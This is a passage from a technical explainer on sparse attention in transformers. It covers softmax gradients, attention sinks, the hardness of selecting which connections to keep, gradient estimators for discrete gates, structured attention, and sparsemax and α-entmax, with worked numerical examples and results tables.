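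In *LASER*, Duvvuri and Dhillon (2024) tried to strengthen these gradients by averaging the exponentials of the values and then taking the logarithm. This reduced test loss by up to 1.7% in their language models. Softmax itself is unchanged, so every weight is still positive.

### Penalties on the weights

Statisticians usually obtain zeros with an L1 penalty, which adds a constant λ times the sum of the numbers' absolute values to the loss. The penalty produces exact zeros because it pushes each number towards zero with the same force, however small the number is.

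An L1 penalty on softmax weights has no effect. The weights in a row are positive and sum to one, so the penalty equals its coefficient λ for every possible row, and its gradient with respect to the scores is zero. Applying the penalty to the scores instead would be worse, because it would pull them all towards zero, and equal scores produce equal weights.

An entropy penalty, λH(p), does have an effect. Its gradient is

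−λpⱼ(log pⱼ + H),

so training raises the score of any token whose weight is above exp(−H) and lowers the rest. In the example H is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.39. "Cat" would gain weight and the other three tokens would lose it. But pⱼ log pⱼ also approaches zero as pⱼ does, so this pressure fades too, only slightly more slowly. The result is a row with one or a few large weights and many tiny ones, through which information can still pass.

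Low-entropy attention can also fall on irrelevant tokens. The entropy penalty does not change a perfectly even row, because every weight is exactly at the threshold. Draye and colleagues avoided both the L1 and entropy problems by penalising separate on-off gates, which do not have to sum to one.

### Gradient descent still favours selection

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, proved that training can concentrate attention without any penalty. Their model classifies an input using one attention head with a single trainable query q. The values stay fixed, so each token helps or hinders the right answer by a fixed amount. As training continues, the query grows longer without limit, while its direction can settle on the solution to this problem:

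minimise the length of q, subject to q · (k_selected − k_other) ≥ 1 for every other token in every input.

The support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups of points, solves this problem. The solution is the maximum-margin direction, which, for a query of a given length, maximises the gap between the selected token's score and the next-highest score.

In one of Tarzanagh and colleagues' illustrations, the best token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the other two have (0, 0) and (1, 0). The solution is approximately q = (−0.099, 0.990). If training has multiplied this query by 5, the other two tokens together get about 1% of the weight. They get 0.006% at a multiple of 10 and about two billionths at 20, and their weight stays above zero at any finite multiple.

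Gradient descent also does not always select the best token. It can settle on one that is only better than its closest rivals, and it is guaranteed to find the best one only when training uses a single input in which all the other tokens are equally bad.

Language modelling may leave several tokens selected even in the limit. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, analysed a one-layer model and found that its combined query-key matrix approaches

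C · W_hard + W_soft, with C growing without bound.

The first part suppresses low-priority tokens, and the second divides the weight among those that remain. Suppose some training texts contain both "cat" and "dog" and end in the same word. If some continue with "cat" and others with "dog", neither word has priority over the other, and both keep a non-zero weight. The proof assumes that the next token already appears in the input, which is often false in real text.

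Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, train the values together with the scores. In their simplified model, attention starts out even and any token could learn to supply the right output. A token whose value starts slightly closer to the target gets a little more weight. Training then improves its value faster than the others', which increases its weight again. Eventually one token holds all the weight, although many spread-out solutions would have fitted equally well. Concentrated attention can therefore be a by-product of training, and which token wins may depend on the random starting values.

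All these results describe the limit of infinite training, which models approach slowly. Varre and colleagues' upper bound on the weight of a losing token shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) also proves a logarithmic rate for ordinary gradient descent. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) found that parameters grow at a logarithmic rate as selection hardens in a task where a model must find a matching token and copy its successor. Many models also train with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so opposes the growth that selection requires.

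### Attention sinks

Large language models often concentrate their attention on a token with no useful content, called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt on the marker that opens the text.

Sinks let a head do nothing. Softmax weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere. Putting it on a token whose value vector is close to zero changes the output least. One head in Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Of the tokens Barbero and colleagues examined, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

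Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax transformers need an attention sink to solve some tasks. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model that attended to ordinary tokens at the other positions could output zero only by making their values almost vanish, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. A nearly perfect one-layer model must therefore put almost all its attention weight on the opening marker at every non-trigger position, making it a sink. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only for at least one position in at least one layer. Attention that replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and does not force weights to sum to one, solves the task without a sink.

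Sinks may also help by limiting how much tokens mix. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much more strongly to other tokens if the opening marker was removed.

Some sinks carry information, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds in image models. In early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so attending to them did almost nothing. In deeper layers, many had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token. Both kinds look the same in an attention matrix, where each appears as a bright column.

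If sinks exist because heads cannot switch off, letting heads switch off should remove them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Predictions also improved slightly. In image models, however, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the idle sinks they could detect but increased the number of sinks that broadcast information.

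Another option is to change the denominator of softmax. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a version that adds 1 to it:

weight(j) = exp(zⱼ) / [1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)].

If 1 is added to the softmax denominator, the weights of four tokens that all score −5 add up to 0.026 instead of 1. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS uses a variant with a learned term in place of the added 1. An L1 penalty would have some effect here, because the total weight can fall. But its gradient with respect to token j's score is λpⱼ(1 − P), where pⱼ is the token's weight and P is the total weight in the row, so the gradient still fades as the token's weight gets small.

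Attention sinks also depend on the training task. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a small model by changing only its training objective. This fits Ran-Milo's proof, in which softmax forces a sink only if the task requires a head to stay idle. The models in the 2026 experiment had only about a million parameters, and gating did not reproduce its published effect at that size, so the experiment is weak evidence about how to remove sinks from large models.

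Large models do not seem to need sinks to predict well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, suppressed them without harming language modelling. But removing a sink does not make attention sparse. Under Qiu and colleagues' gate, each row of weights still sums to one, so the 42 percentage points of attention removed from the first token went to other tokens.

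### Approximately sparse is still dense

Most attention weights in a trained model are nonetheless very small. Duvvuri and Dhillon found that about 80% of those in a language model with 2.2 billion parameters were below 0.001, and about 20% were below one ten-millionth. Softmax can also closely approximate sparse patterns. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* proves that one fixed pair of query and key matrices can, given suitable inputs, approximate any attention matrix with a limited number of non-zero entries per row and column. For a fixed precision, the dimension of the query and key vectors needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens.

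Trained attention is therefore dense in its number of non-zero weights but approximately sparse in their sizes. Many of the small weights are not negligible. Duvvuri and Dhillon trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, for which the average weight under a causal mask is about 0.002, so a weight just below 0.001 is nearly half the average.

Attention sinks make the size of an attention weight an even worse guide to which edges matter. If a head puts 80% of its weight on a token whose value vector is zero, its whole output comes from the other 20%. Keeping only the largest weight would delete every edge that contributes to the output.

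Deleting small attention weights from a trained model is therefore risky. Draye and colleagues report that limiting each token to its k highest-scoring connections after training severely degrades a model's performance. Their own method removed far more connections with little loss of performance, but it did so gradually, while the rest of the model continued to train.

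## Why choosing which connections to keep is a hard optimisation problem

There are 635,376 ways to choose which four entries in a row of 64 attention weights are non-zero. A head with 64 such rows has about 10³⁷¹ possible patterns, far too many to try one by one. Training normally avoids this kind of search by following the gradient, but a connection is either present or absent, so there is no gradient to follow.

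### The best set of connections

Choosing which connections to keep is hard because the usefulness of each one depends on which others the model keeps. If each connection had a fixed usefulness, sorting the 64 numbers in a row would give the best four, despite the many possible combinations.

Suppose a head should output (1, 1, 0) and can attend to tokens A, B and C, whose values are (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5). The best single token is C, with a squared error of 0.25. The best pair is A and B, which give exactly the right output when each has a weight of 0.5. A greedy method that picks C first and then adds the best partner still has a squared error of 0.22.

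Statisticians call this problem best-subset selection. The goal is to approximate a target vector with as few columns of a matrix as possible. Natarajan proved in 1995 that the problem is NP-hard, as Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) explain in *Variable Selection is Hard*. An algorithm that solved every case efficiently could also be used to solve a large class of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists.

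The proof starts from a covering problem already known to be NP-hard. Given n items and a list of groups of three, the task is to determine whether some of the groups cover every item exactly once. Each group becomes a column with three ones and zeros elsewhere, and the target is a column of ones. Any combination of columns close to the target must cover every item. This takes at least n/3 columns, and n/3 are enough only if none overlap. An exact cover therefore exists if and only if the smallest subset of columns that comes close to the target has size n/3.

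Finding even an approximate answer is hard. Foster and colleagues proved, under a slightly stronger assumption, that no efficient algorithm always succeeds, even if it may use many times more columns than necessary and miss the target by a wide margin. For a target of m numbers, the permitted squared error can grow like m^0.99, while an answer of all zeros has an error of m.

These results concern the worst case. Greedy selection is guaranteed to do well when the columns are sufficiently independent of one another, and so is an L1 penalty under a related condition. Even problems built from Natarajan's proof can be easy. In tests on such problems, *A Risk Ratio Comparison of l0 and l1 Penalized Regression* (2015) found that a greedy method always chose the smallest possible subset, while the L1 penalty chose more columns than necessary.

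The theorem assumes a fixed matrix, but a transformer learns its value vectors at the same time as it learns where to attend. In the example above, training could change the value of C to (1, 1, 0), which would make the greedy choice perfect. NP-hardness therefore does not show that gradient descent must fail to find a good sparse model, but it does mean that there is no general way to check whether a smaller set of connections would have worked. When Draye and colleagues reduced GPT-2 to 0.22% of its connections, they showed that the model could work without the rest, but not that 0.22% was the minimum.

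### Estimating a gradient for one gate

Even with a single connection, the gradient gives no information about whether to keep it. Suppose a gate z is open (z = 1) and keeps the connection when a learned score a is above zero, and is otherwise closed (z = 0) and removes it. Suppose also that the loss is 0.36 with the gate open and 0.16 with it closed. Lowering a from 2 to 1 leaves the loss at 0.36, so the slope is zero. The loss changes only at a = 0, where it jumps. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* points out that any rule that picks the highest-scoring option has the same problem, because its output is constant almost everywhere and its gradient there is zero.

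The usual remedy is to make the choice random, so that the gate opens with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). The expected loss is then 0.16 + 0.2p, which changes smoothly with a and has slope 0.2p(1 − p) with respect to a. At p = 0.3 the slope is 0.042, so gradient descent would lower a and make the gate more likely to close, which is correct because the loss is lower with the gate closed.

This calculation is easy for one gate, but for 64 gates that affect one another, the exact expected loss requires running the model on 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 10¹⁹. Training therefore has to estimate the slope from a few samples, and there are three standard ways to do this. Two of them also require the loss when a gate is partly open. Suppose this loss is L(z) = (z − 0.4)², which matches the two values above but falls to zero at z = 0.4.

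The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, samples the gate, measures the loss and uses

estimate = L(z) · (z − p).

If the gate is open, the estimate is 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.252. If it is closed, the estimate is 0.16 × (−0.3) = −0.048. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.042, which equals the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased. The estimator never uses the loss for a partly open gate, so it works even if the rest of the system can only accept zeros and ones. But 70% of the samples have the wrong sign. Subtracting the average loss from L(z) reduces this noise without changing the average estimate.

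The straight-through estimator, which Hinton proposed in a 2012 lecture, uses the hard gate to compute the output but pretends that the gate was smooth when computing the gradient. In one common version,

estimate = L′(z) · p(1 − p),

where L′ is the slope of L. An open gate gives 1.2 × 0.21 = 0.252 and a closed one gives −0.8 × 0.21 = −0.168, for an average of −0.042. This has the right size and the wrong sign. When the gate is closed, opening it slightly would reduce the loss, but the gate can only open fully, which would increase it. The estimator is therefore biased. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) states that the sign is right for a single layer of gates, though not necessarily for several. Even for one gate, however, this fails if the loss dips between the two settings, as it does here.

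Gumbel-softmax replaces the hard gate with a soft, noisy one:

z = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + noise)/τ)), with noise = log u − log(1 − u),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close z comes to 0 or 1. The noise makes z exceed one half with probability p, so at a very low temperature the soft gate behaves almost exactly like the random hard one. Because z now depends smoothly on a, ordinary gradients are available. They are correct for the soft gate but biased for the hard one. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) notes that their variance grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

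The table compares the estimators at p = 0.3, where the correct slope is 0.042. The spread is the standard deviation of a single estimate.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.042 | 0.14 |
| REINFORCE, average loss subtracted | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| Straight-through | −0.042 | 0.19 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.28 |
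| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.91 |

REINFORCE looks best here only because there is one gate. Its estimate for each gate uses the whole model's loss, which also varies with every other gate. A head with 64 tokens has 4,096 possible edges. If each had a gate like this one and their losses added up, the noise in each estimate would be about 64 times the slope, even after subtracting the average loss. The straight-through estimate would be no noisier than with one gate, because it uses only the slope for its own gate. This is why *MuProp* (2015) describes straight-through as biased but low in variance. Straight-through works well in many applications, although *MuProp*'s unbiased estimator clearly beat it on some tasks.

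The noise matters in practice. *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction* (2018) reports high variance in an earlier model whose hard attention was trained with REINFORCE. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* describes a game in which one network selects one of 16 images and sends one of 256 code words to a second network, which has to identify the image. The best method based on random samples, a form of REINFORCE, succeeded 55% of the time. Summing over all 256 words during training raised this to 93%, but such a sum is practical only when there are few options.

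Straight-through methods and relaxations such as Gumbel-softmax can also reach the same accuracy with different structures. On a task where researchers knew the correct discrete choices, the two performed about equally well. The relaxations seemed to train faster and depended less on the starting point, but they were worse at recovering the correct choices. This is a serious drawback if people are meant to read the connections as an explanation.

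### Training transformers with hard attention

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains small transformers that researchers can convert into Python code. An attention head uses a learned matching rule to select one position and copies a value from it. Training uses Gumbel-softmax and anneals its temperature, lowering it from a high starting value until each choice is nearly discrete.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) explains that, early in training, a head in such a model can mix several candidate inputs instead of choosing one. This is risky because the model may come to rely on a mixture that later disappears. For the gate above, the soft version's loss is lowest at z = 0.4, a value a hard gate cannot take.

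Making attention hard from the start can work much worse than hardening it gradually. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), each query takes information only from the most recent token whose key matches it exactly. When a model with 77 million parameters used this rule from the first step, with a smooth substitute for the gradient, no query ever matched a key. Every attention output therefore stayed at zero, and the model learned to predict text without attention. Its final loss was 5.497 nats (a perplexity of about 244), compared with 3.542 nats (about 35) for a model whose attention hardened gradually. Late in the gradual run, the soft and hard versions of the model had nearly the same loss.

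How quickly the temperature falls also matters, at least in related models. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) trained a network that writes short programs in its own discrete code, and lowering the temperature too quickly severely damaged its performance.

Gradual hardening worked in a language model of 77 million parameters. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), a theoretical study, therefore goes too far in calling it "infeasible" in practice to train transformers in which each token attends to exactly one other. But the successes involve small models and carefully chosen schedules, so they do not contradict the observation by Veličković and colleagues that large transformers tend to train poorly with hard attention.

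### A different pattern for every input

Removing parameters from a network means choosing one subset of a fixed list. The model computes attention weights afresh for each input, so they are not on that list. A rule about which connections may exist therefore restricts the function that maps each input to a pattern of connections. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts of 64 tokens, and the function has to give an acceptable pattern for each.

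The model cannot choose the attention pattern for each input independently, because the same query and key matrices produce them all. Removing an unhelpful edge in one sentence means changing parameters that also determine the edges in every other sentence. A gate whose score depends on the input has the same problem. Training can also check the number of edges only on the training texts, so a penalty that leaves three edges per row there may leave thirty on an unfamiliar text. Building a limit of four edges per row into the attention function enforces that limit on every input, but the model may still keep the wrong edges.

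Removing the edge from "the" to "down" also leaves an indirect path through "cat". If "cat" takes 0.5 of its input from "the" in one layer, and "down" takes 0.6 of its input from "cat" in the next, the indirect path has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, generated a chain of three items, each from the one before, and hid it among random items. Starting from the last item in the chain, a model had to predict a number that depended on the first two. One layer of ordinary attention could not learn the task, but two layers could. If P is the attention matrix, the entries of P² give the total weight of all two-step routes between tokens. Replacing P with P + P² in a single layer brought its performance close to that of two layers, with no extra parameters.

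The same extra reach makes a constraint harder to enforce. If an influence helps prediction, training can learn an indirect path that avoids the forbidden edge, so ruling out the influence requires controlling paths through all the layers.

### Constraints that connect the rows

Singh and Buckley interpret attention as inference about a hidden graph whose edges connect the tokens. In their account, the attention scores determine the probability of each possible graph, and a head outputs the average of what it would compute for each graph, weighted by these probabilities.

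Averaging over graphs sounds impossibly expensive. If each of 64 tokens takes information from exactly one token, there are 64⁶⁴ graphs, or about 10¹¹⁶. Ordinary attention avoids the problem by assuming that each row chooses independently. If wᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) and a graph's weight is the product of the weights of its edges, the total over all graphs is

(w₁₁ + … + w₁ₙ) × (w₂₁ + … + w₂ₙ) × … × (wₙ₁ + … + wₙₙ).

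Multiplying out the brackets would give one term for each graph, but this expansion is unnecessary. Each bracket is the softmax denominator for one row, so 4,096 exponentials are enough to compute the product. Singh and Buckley's account covers a single head, not interactions among heads and layers.

The rows remain independent when each must keep exactly k entries. For a 64-token row with k = 4, a simple recurrence that adds one token at a time can sum over all 635,376 possible supports in about 256 steps. A matching or a tree constrains the rows jointly, so the product above includes forbidden patterns, and the model must instead sum over only the permitted ones.

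For trees, a nineteenth-century result called the matrix-tree theorem gives this sum. Choose a root and make a table for the other tokens. The diagonal entry for token i is the total weight of all its possible parents, including the root, and the entry for i and another token j is −wᵢⱼ. The determinant of the table is the sum over all trees with that root. With four tokens and all weights equal to 1, the table is

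| | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Token 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Token 4 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Its determinant is 16, and four possible roots give 64 trees. For n tokens, a computer can find the determinant in roughly n³ steps.

For matchings, the sum is the permanent of the matrix of weights. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For two tokens, the determinant is w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁ and the permanent is w₁₁w₂₂ + w₁₂w₂₁. Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change the determinant, so a computer can simplify the matrix step by step until the determinant is easy to calculate. This method fails for the permanent because the same row operations can change its value. Computing the permanent is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, and the best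 exact methods for 64 tokens take on the order of 2⁶⁴ steps. Randomised algorithms can approximate it in polynomial time, but they are far too slow to run at every step of training.

Finding the single best pattern is often easier than summing over all of them.

| Constraint | Best single pattern | Sum over all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly k entries per row | Sort each row | About nk steps per row |
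| Tree | Efficient spanning-tree algorithm | Determinant |
| One-to-one matching | Efficient assignment algorithm | Permanent, #P-hard |
| Causal graph with no fixed order | NP-hard | No efficient exact method known |

The table assumes that a pattern's score is the sum of the scores of its edges. If the value of one edge depends on another, as in the example with tokens A, B and C, even the easy cases can become hard. The problem in the last row is easier under a causal mask, because edges that always run from earlier to later tokens cannot form a loop.

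For matchings, a model can therefore find the best pattern but cannot easily get a useful gradient from it. The best pattern stays the same under small changes in the scores, so its gradient is zero. The logarithm of the sum is smooth, and its derivative with respect to score(i, j) is the probability that the edge from j to i is present. For a single row, this probability is the ordinary softmax weight. A model that cannot compute the sum needs one of the estimators above or a different relaxation.

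Some structured forms of attention use only constraints whose sums are feasible to compute. *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) describes models that attend to continuous segments of a text or to parts of a tree. These models outperformed ordinary attention on tasks that included translation and question answering.

Even an exact sum does not produce sparse attention, because an average of trees is usually not a tree. If the four tokens above have equal scores, each one is the root in a quarter of the trees and attends to each of the other three in a quarter of them. Recording the root on the diagonal gives a matrix in which every entry is 0.25. Averaging the 24 matchings of four tokens gives the same matrix. Every pattern in each average satisfies its constraint, but the resulting matrix is completely dense, and the constraint can't be identified from it.

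### What transformers can represent, and what GPUs run quickly

Softmax attention can closely approximate hard attention, so none of this is due to a limit on the patterns it can represent. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), if the highest score in a row of n tokens exceeds all the others by at least γ, the softmax weights differ from those of hard attention by at most 2n · exp(−γ) in total. For 1,000 tokens and a gap of 20, that is about four millionths. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) extends this to whole transformers, with a temperature that depends on the smallest gap.

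*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* proves a more general result about approximating sparse patterns, allowing several non-zero entries per row with different weights. The proof starts from a table of scores that would produce the desired pattern, with zeros for unwanted edges and large positive numbers for the rest. A random projection then compresses the table into short queries and keys while nearly preserving the dot products. The required dimension grows with the square of the number of non-zero entries per row, but only about doubles when the number of tokens rises from a thousand to a million. The proof also works under a causal mask.

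The constants are large, however. For 1,024 tokens, with one non-zero entry per row and unwanted weights below 1% of the wanted one, the formula requires queries and keys of about 12,500 numbers, while attention heads typically use 64 or 128. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how the required size grows than for estimating the size of a real head. It also uses an input constructed for each pattern, whereas a trained model must produce the right pattern from whatever input it is given. The theorem shows that suitable parameters and inputs exist, but not that training can find them.

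Hardware creates a separate difficulty, because GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, get their speed from processing matrices in solid blocks. They can save time by skipping a block only if every entry in it is zero. Suppose each row of a 64 × 64 attention matrix has four randomly placed non-zero entries, and the GPU works in blocks of 16 × 16. Almost 94% of the entries are zero, but the chance that a given block is empty is about 6 in a billion, so the GPU would have to process all 16 blocks. The model may also have to compute every score to determine which entries to remove. Scattered zeros can still block information and make a model easier to interpret, but they may save no computation, which gives developers little commercial reason to train large models with them.

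## Attention functions that produce exact zeros

Gradient descent can learn to cut connections if the function that turns attention scores into weights can return exactly zero. Sparsemax and α-entmax are two such functions, and each replaces softmax without changing the rest of the transformer. On one retrieval task, small models with a version of α-entmax still worked on inputs a thousand times longer than those in training, but only when it was combined with a particular position encoding and a multiplier that depends on the input's length.

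### Sparsemax

Sparsemax, which comes from *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), returns the row of weights that lies closest to the row of scores:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises (p₁ − z₁)² + … + (pₙ − zₙ)², where every pⱼ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

Mathematicians call this a projection onto the simplex, which is the set of all rows of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For three tokens the simplex is a triangle. At each corner one token has all the weight, and along each side at least one token has none. The closest point to a row of scores often lies on a side or at a corner, where some weights are exactly zero, whereas softmax always returns a point inside the triangle, where every weight is positive.

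The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and turns negative results into zeros:

pⱼ = max(zⱼ − τ, 0), with τ set so that the weights sum to one.

Suppose the scores are (2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2). If only the first token had any weight, the threshold τ would be 2.0 − 1 = 1.0, but the second score is above 1.0, so the second token must have weight too. With two tokens, τ is (3.8 − 1)/2 = 1.4, and the third score is also above τ. With three tokens, τ is (5.4 − 1)/3 ≈ 1.467. The fourth score is below this, so the search stops, and the weights are approximately (0.533, 0.333, 0.133, 0, 0).

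### Between softmax and sparsemax

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) joins softmax and sparsemax in a single family called α-entmax. In the optimisation problem that softmax solves, α-entmax replaces the entropy term with another reward for spreading the weight out, and so maximises

p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ + [(p₁ − p₁^α) + … + (pₙ − pₙ^α)] / (α(α − 1)).

For α above 1, the slope of the new term at a weight of zero is 1/(α(α − 1)) instead of infinite, so a token with a low enough score isn't worth any weight. The solution is

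pⱼ = max((α − 1)zⱼ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1)).

It approaches softmax as α approaches 1, and it equals sparsemax at α = 2. Most experiments use α = 1.5.

| Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.287 | 0.390 | 0.533 |
| 1.8 | 0.235 | 0.275 | 0.333 |
| 1.6 | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.133 |
| 1.4 | 0.157 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.129 | 0.050 | 0 |

A token always gets zero weight if its score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest one. That gap is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax, which is why 1.5-entmax can keep all of these five closely spaced tokens. In "the cat sat down", with scores of 0, 2, 1 and −1, 1.5-entmax gives 0.83 to "cat", 0.17 to "sat" and zero to the other two, while sparsemax gives all the weight to "cat".

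### Gradients on and off the support

Sparsemax is piecewise linear, with kinks where a token enters or leaves the support. It has a gradient everywhere except at these kinks, which training almost never hits exactly. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) proved in *AdaSplash-2* that α-entmax has no kinks for α between 1 and 2.

Let gⱼ again be the rate at which the loss rises with extra weight on token j. The derivative of entmax in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* implies that

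∂L/∂zⱼ = sⱼ(gⱼ − ĝ), where sⱼ = pⱼ^(2 − α) if pⱼ > 0 and sⱼ = 0 if pⱼ = 0,

and ĝ is the average of the g's weighted by s. Under softmax sⱼ is simply pⱼ. Under 1.5-entmax it is the square root of pⱼ, which fades more slowly as the weight shrinks, and under sparsemax it stays at 1 until the token is gone. The earlier rough calculation gave 900/c units of time for a softmax weight to fall from 0.01 to 0.001, where c measures how much worse than average the token is. The same calculation gives about 2.3/c for 1.5-entmax and roughly 0.01/c for sparsemax.

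Once a token's weight is zero, its gradient is zero too. If the model has dropped a useful token, the loss on that input cannot directly restore its weight. The token can regain weight only if something else changes, such as the shared query and key matrices during training on other texts. When a single token has all the weight, the gradient is zero for the whole row.

This makes very high values of α risky. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in which a small network, trained on sets of up to 16 items, names the class of the highest-priority item. On sets of 4,096 items, accuracy rose from 36.8% at α = 1.5 to 53.4% at α = 16, then fell to 28.1% at α = 64, a drop they attribute to the lost gradients. Softmax with a very low fixed temperature reached 43.4% without producing exact zeros, close to the 44.6%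 of sparsemax and above the 22.6% that Veličković and colleagues had reported for softmax.

### A different α for each head

In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins made α a learned parameter, with a separate value between 1 and 2 for every head. To train it, they derived a formula for how the attention weights change with α. They trained six-layer translation models on four language pairs and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The models with learned α scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than softmax models and trained at 75% of their speed. Models with α fixed at 1.5 trained at 90% of the speed of softmax models, and their scores ranged from 0.1 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

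Most of the heads they tracked became denser early in training, and some turned sparse after about a thousand steps. In the encoder, the final values of α formed two clusters, one near 2 and the other between 1 and 1.5. Many heads ended up fully dense, which the researchers took as a sign that a transformer with only sparse heads may not be the best one.

### Why entmax can stay focused on long inputs

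The dispersion theorem does not cover entmax, and Vasylenko and colleagues worked out what happens instead. Suppose k relevant tokens share one score and all the others share a lower one. If the gap between the two scores is at least

k^(−(α − 1)) / (α − 1),

each relevant token gets a weight of exactly 1/k, however many irrelevant tokens there are. For four relevant tokens and α = 1.5, the required gap is 1. For softmax to keep 90% of its weight on those four, the gap must be 7.7 with a thousand tokens and 14.6 with a million.

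With a smaller gap, where one token scores 1 above all the rest, 1.5-entmax gives every token some weight. The top token's share still approaches 0.25 as the input grows, while under softmax it approaches zero.

These results show that entmax can avoid dispersion, but it does not always do so. If all the scores are equal, entmax spreads its weight evenly, just as softmax does. The general guarantee requires the number of tokens in the support to grow more slowly than the input length, and entmax does not ensure this.

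The same is true of representational collapse. Vasylenko and colleagues constructed two inputs that are identical except that one has an extra copy of the last token. Every earlier token scores 0, and each copy of the last token scores 0.5. When there is one copy, sparsemax gives it about half the weight and spreads the rest thinly over the earlier tokens. When there are two, sparsemax gives each exactly half and the earlier tokens nothing. The two outputs therefore differ by a fixed amount at any input length.

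Sparse attention also leaves fewer paths through the layers. If each row of the attention matrix keeps s of n tokens, the number of paths through L layers grows like s^L instead of n^L. In an eight-layer model that copied sequences of 256 tokens, gradients were up to six times as large with entmax as with softmax. Larger gradients should help the model learn to use distant tokens, provided the remaining paths include the ones the task needs.

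### A multiplier and a position encoding

A fixed α and temperature can also cut too much. The range of normally distributed scores widens as the input grows, so more and more tokens fall below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply each score by

δ + β(log n)^γ

before applying entmax, and call the result ASEntmax. Each head computes β and γ from the token's own vector. The exponent γ can be positive, which sharpens attention on longer inputs, or negative, which softens it. To choose this form, they trained a language model with 120 million parameters and a separate multiplier for every position in every head. The formula matched these multipliers better than a plain logarithm did, but it explained only 17% of their variation overall.

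Position encodings matter more with entmax than with softmax, because changing a score can remove an edge altogether. The ALiBi encoding subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Under softmax, this gradually reduces the weight of distant tokens, while under entmax their weight becomes exactly zero beyond a certain distance. For example, with α = 1.5, scores that range over 6 points and a penalty of 0.5 per position, no token more than 17 positions back can have any weight. A rotary encoding makes scores rise and fall with distance, so tokens can have zero weight at some distances but not at others.

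Vasylenko and colleagues mostly use NAPE, in which half the heads have ALiBi and the other half have no position encoding. The ALiBi heads attend to nearby tokens, and the others can attend to relevant tokens at any distance.

### Separating the encoding from the zeros

The main test is a retrieval task. The input lists pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long, and ends with four keys whose values the model must write out. Training inputs were at most 64 tokens long. The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct, as reported in the final version of the paper (ICLR 2026).

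| Position encoding | Attention function | 128 tokens | 1,024 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Softmax | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotary | ASEntmax | 66.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALiBi | Softmax | 100.0 | 98.0 | 6.8 | 0 |
| ALiBi | Entmax | 97.5 | 44.7 | 0 | 0 |
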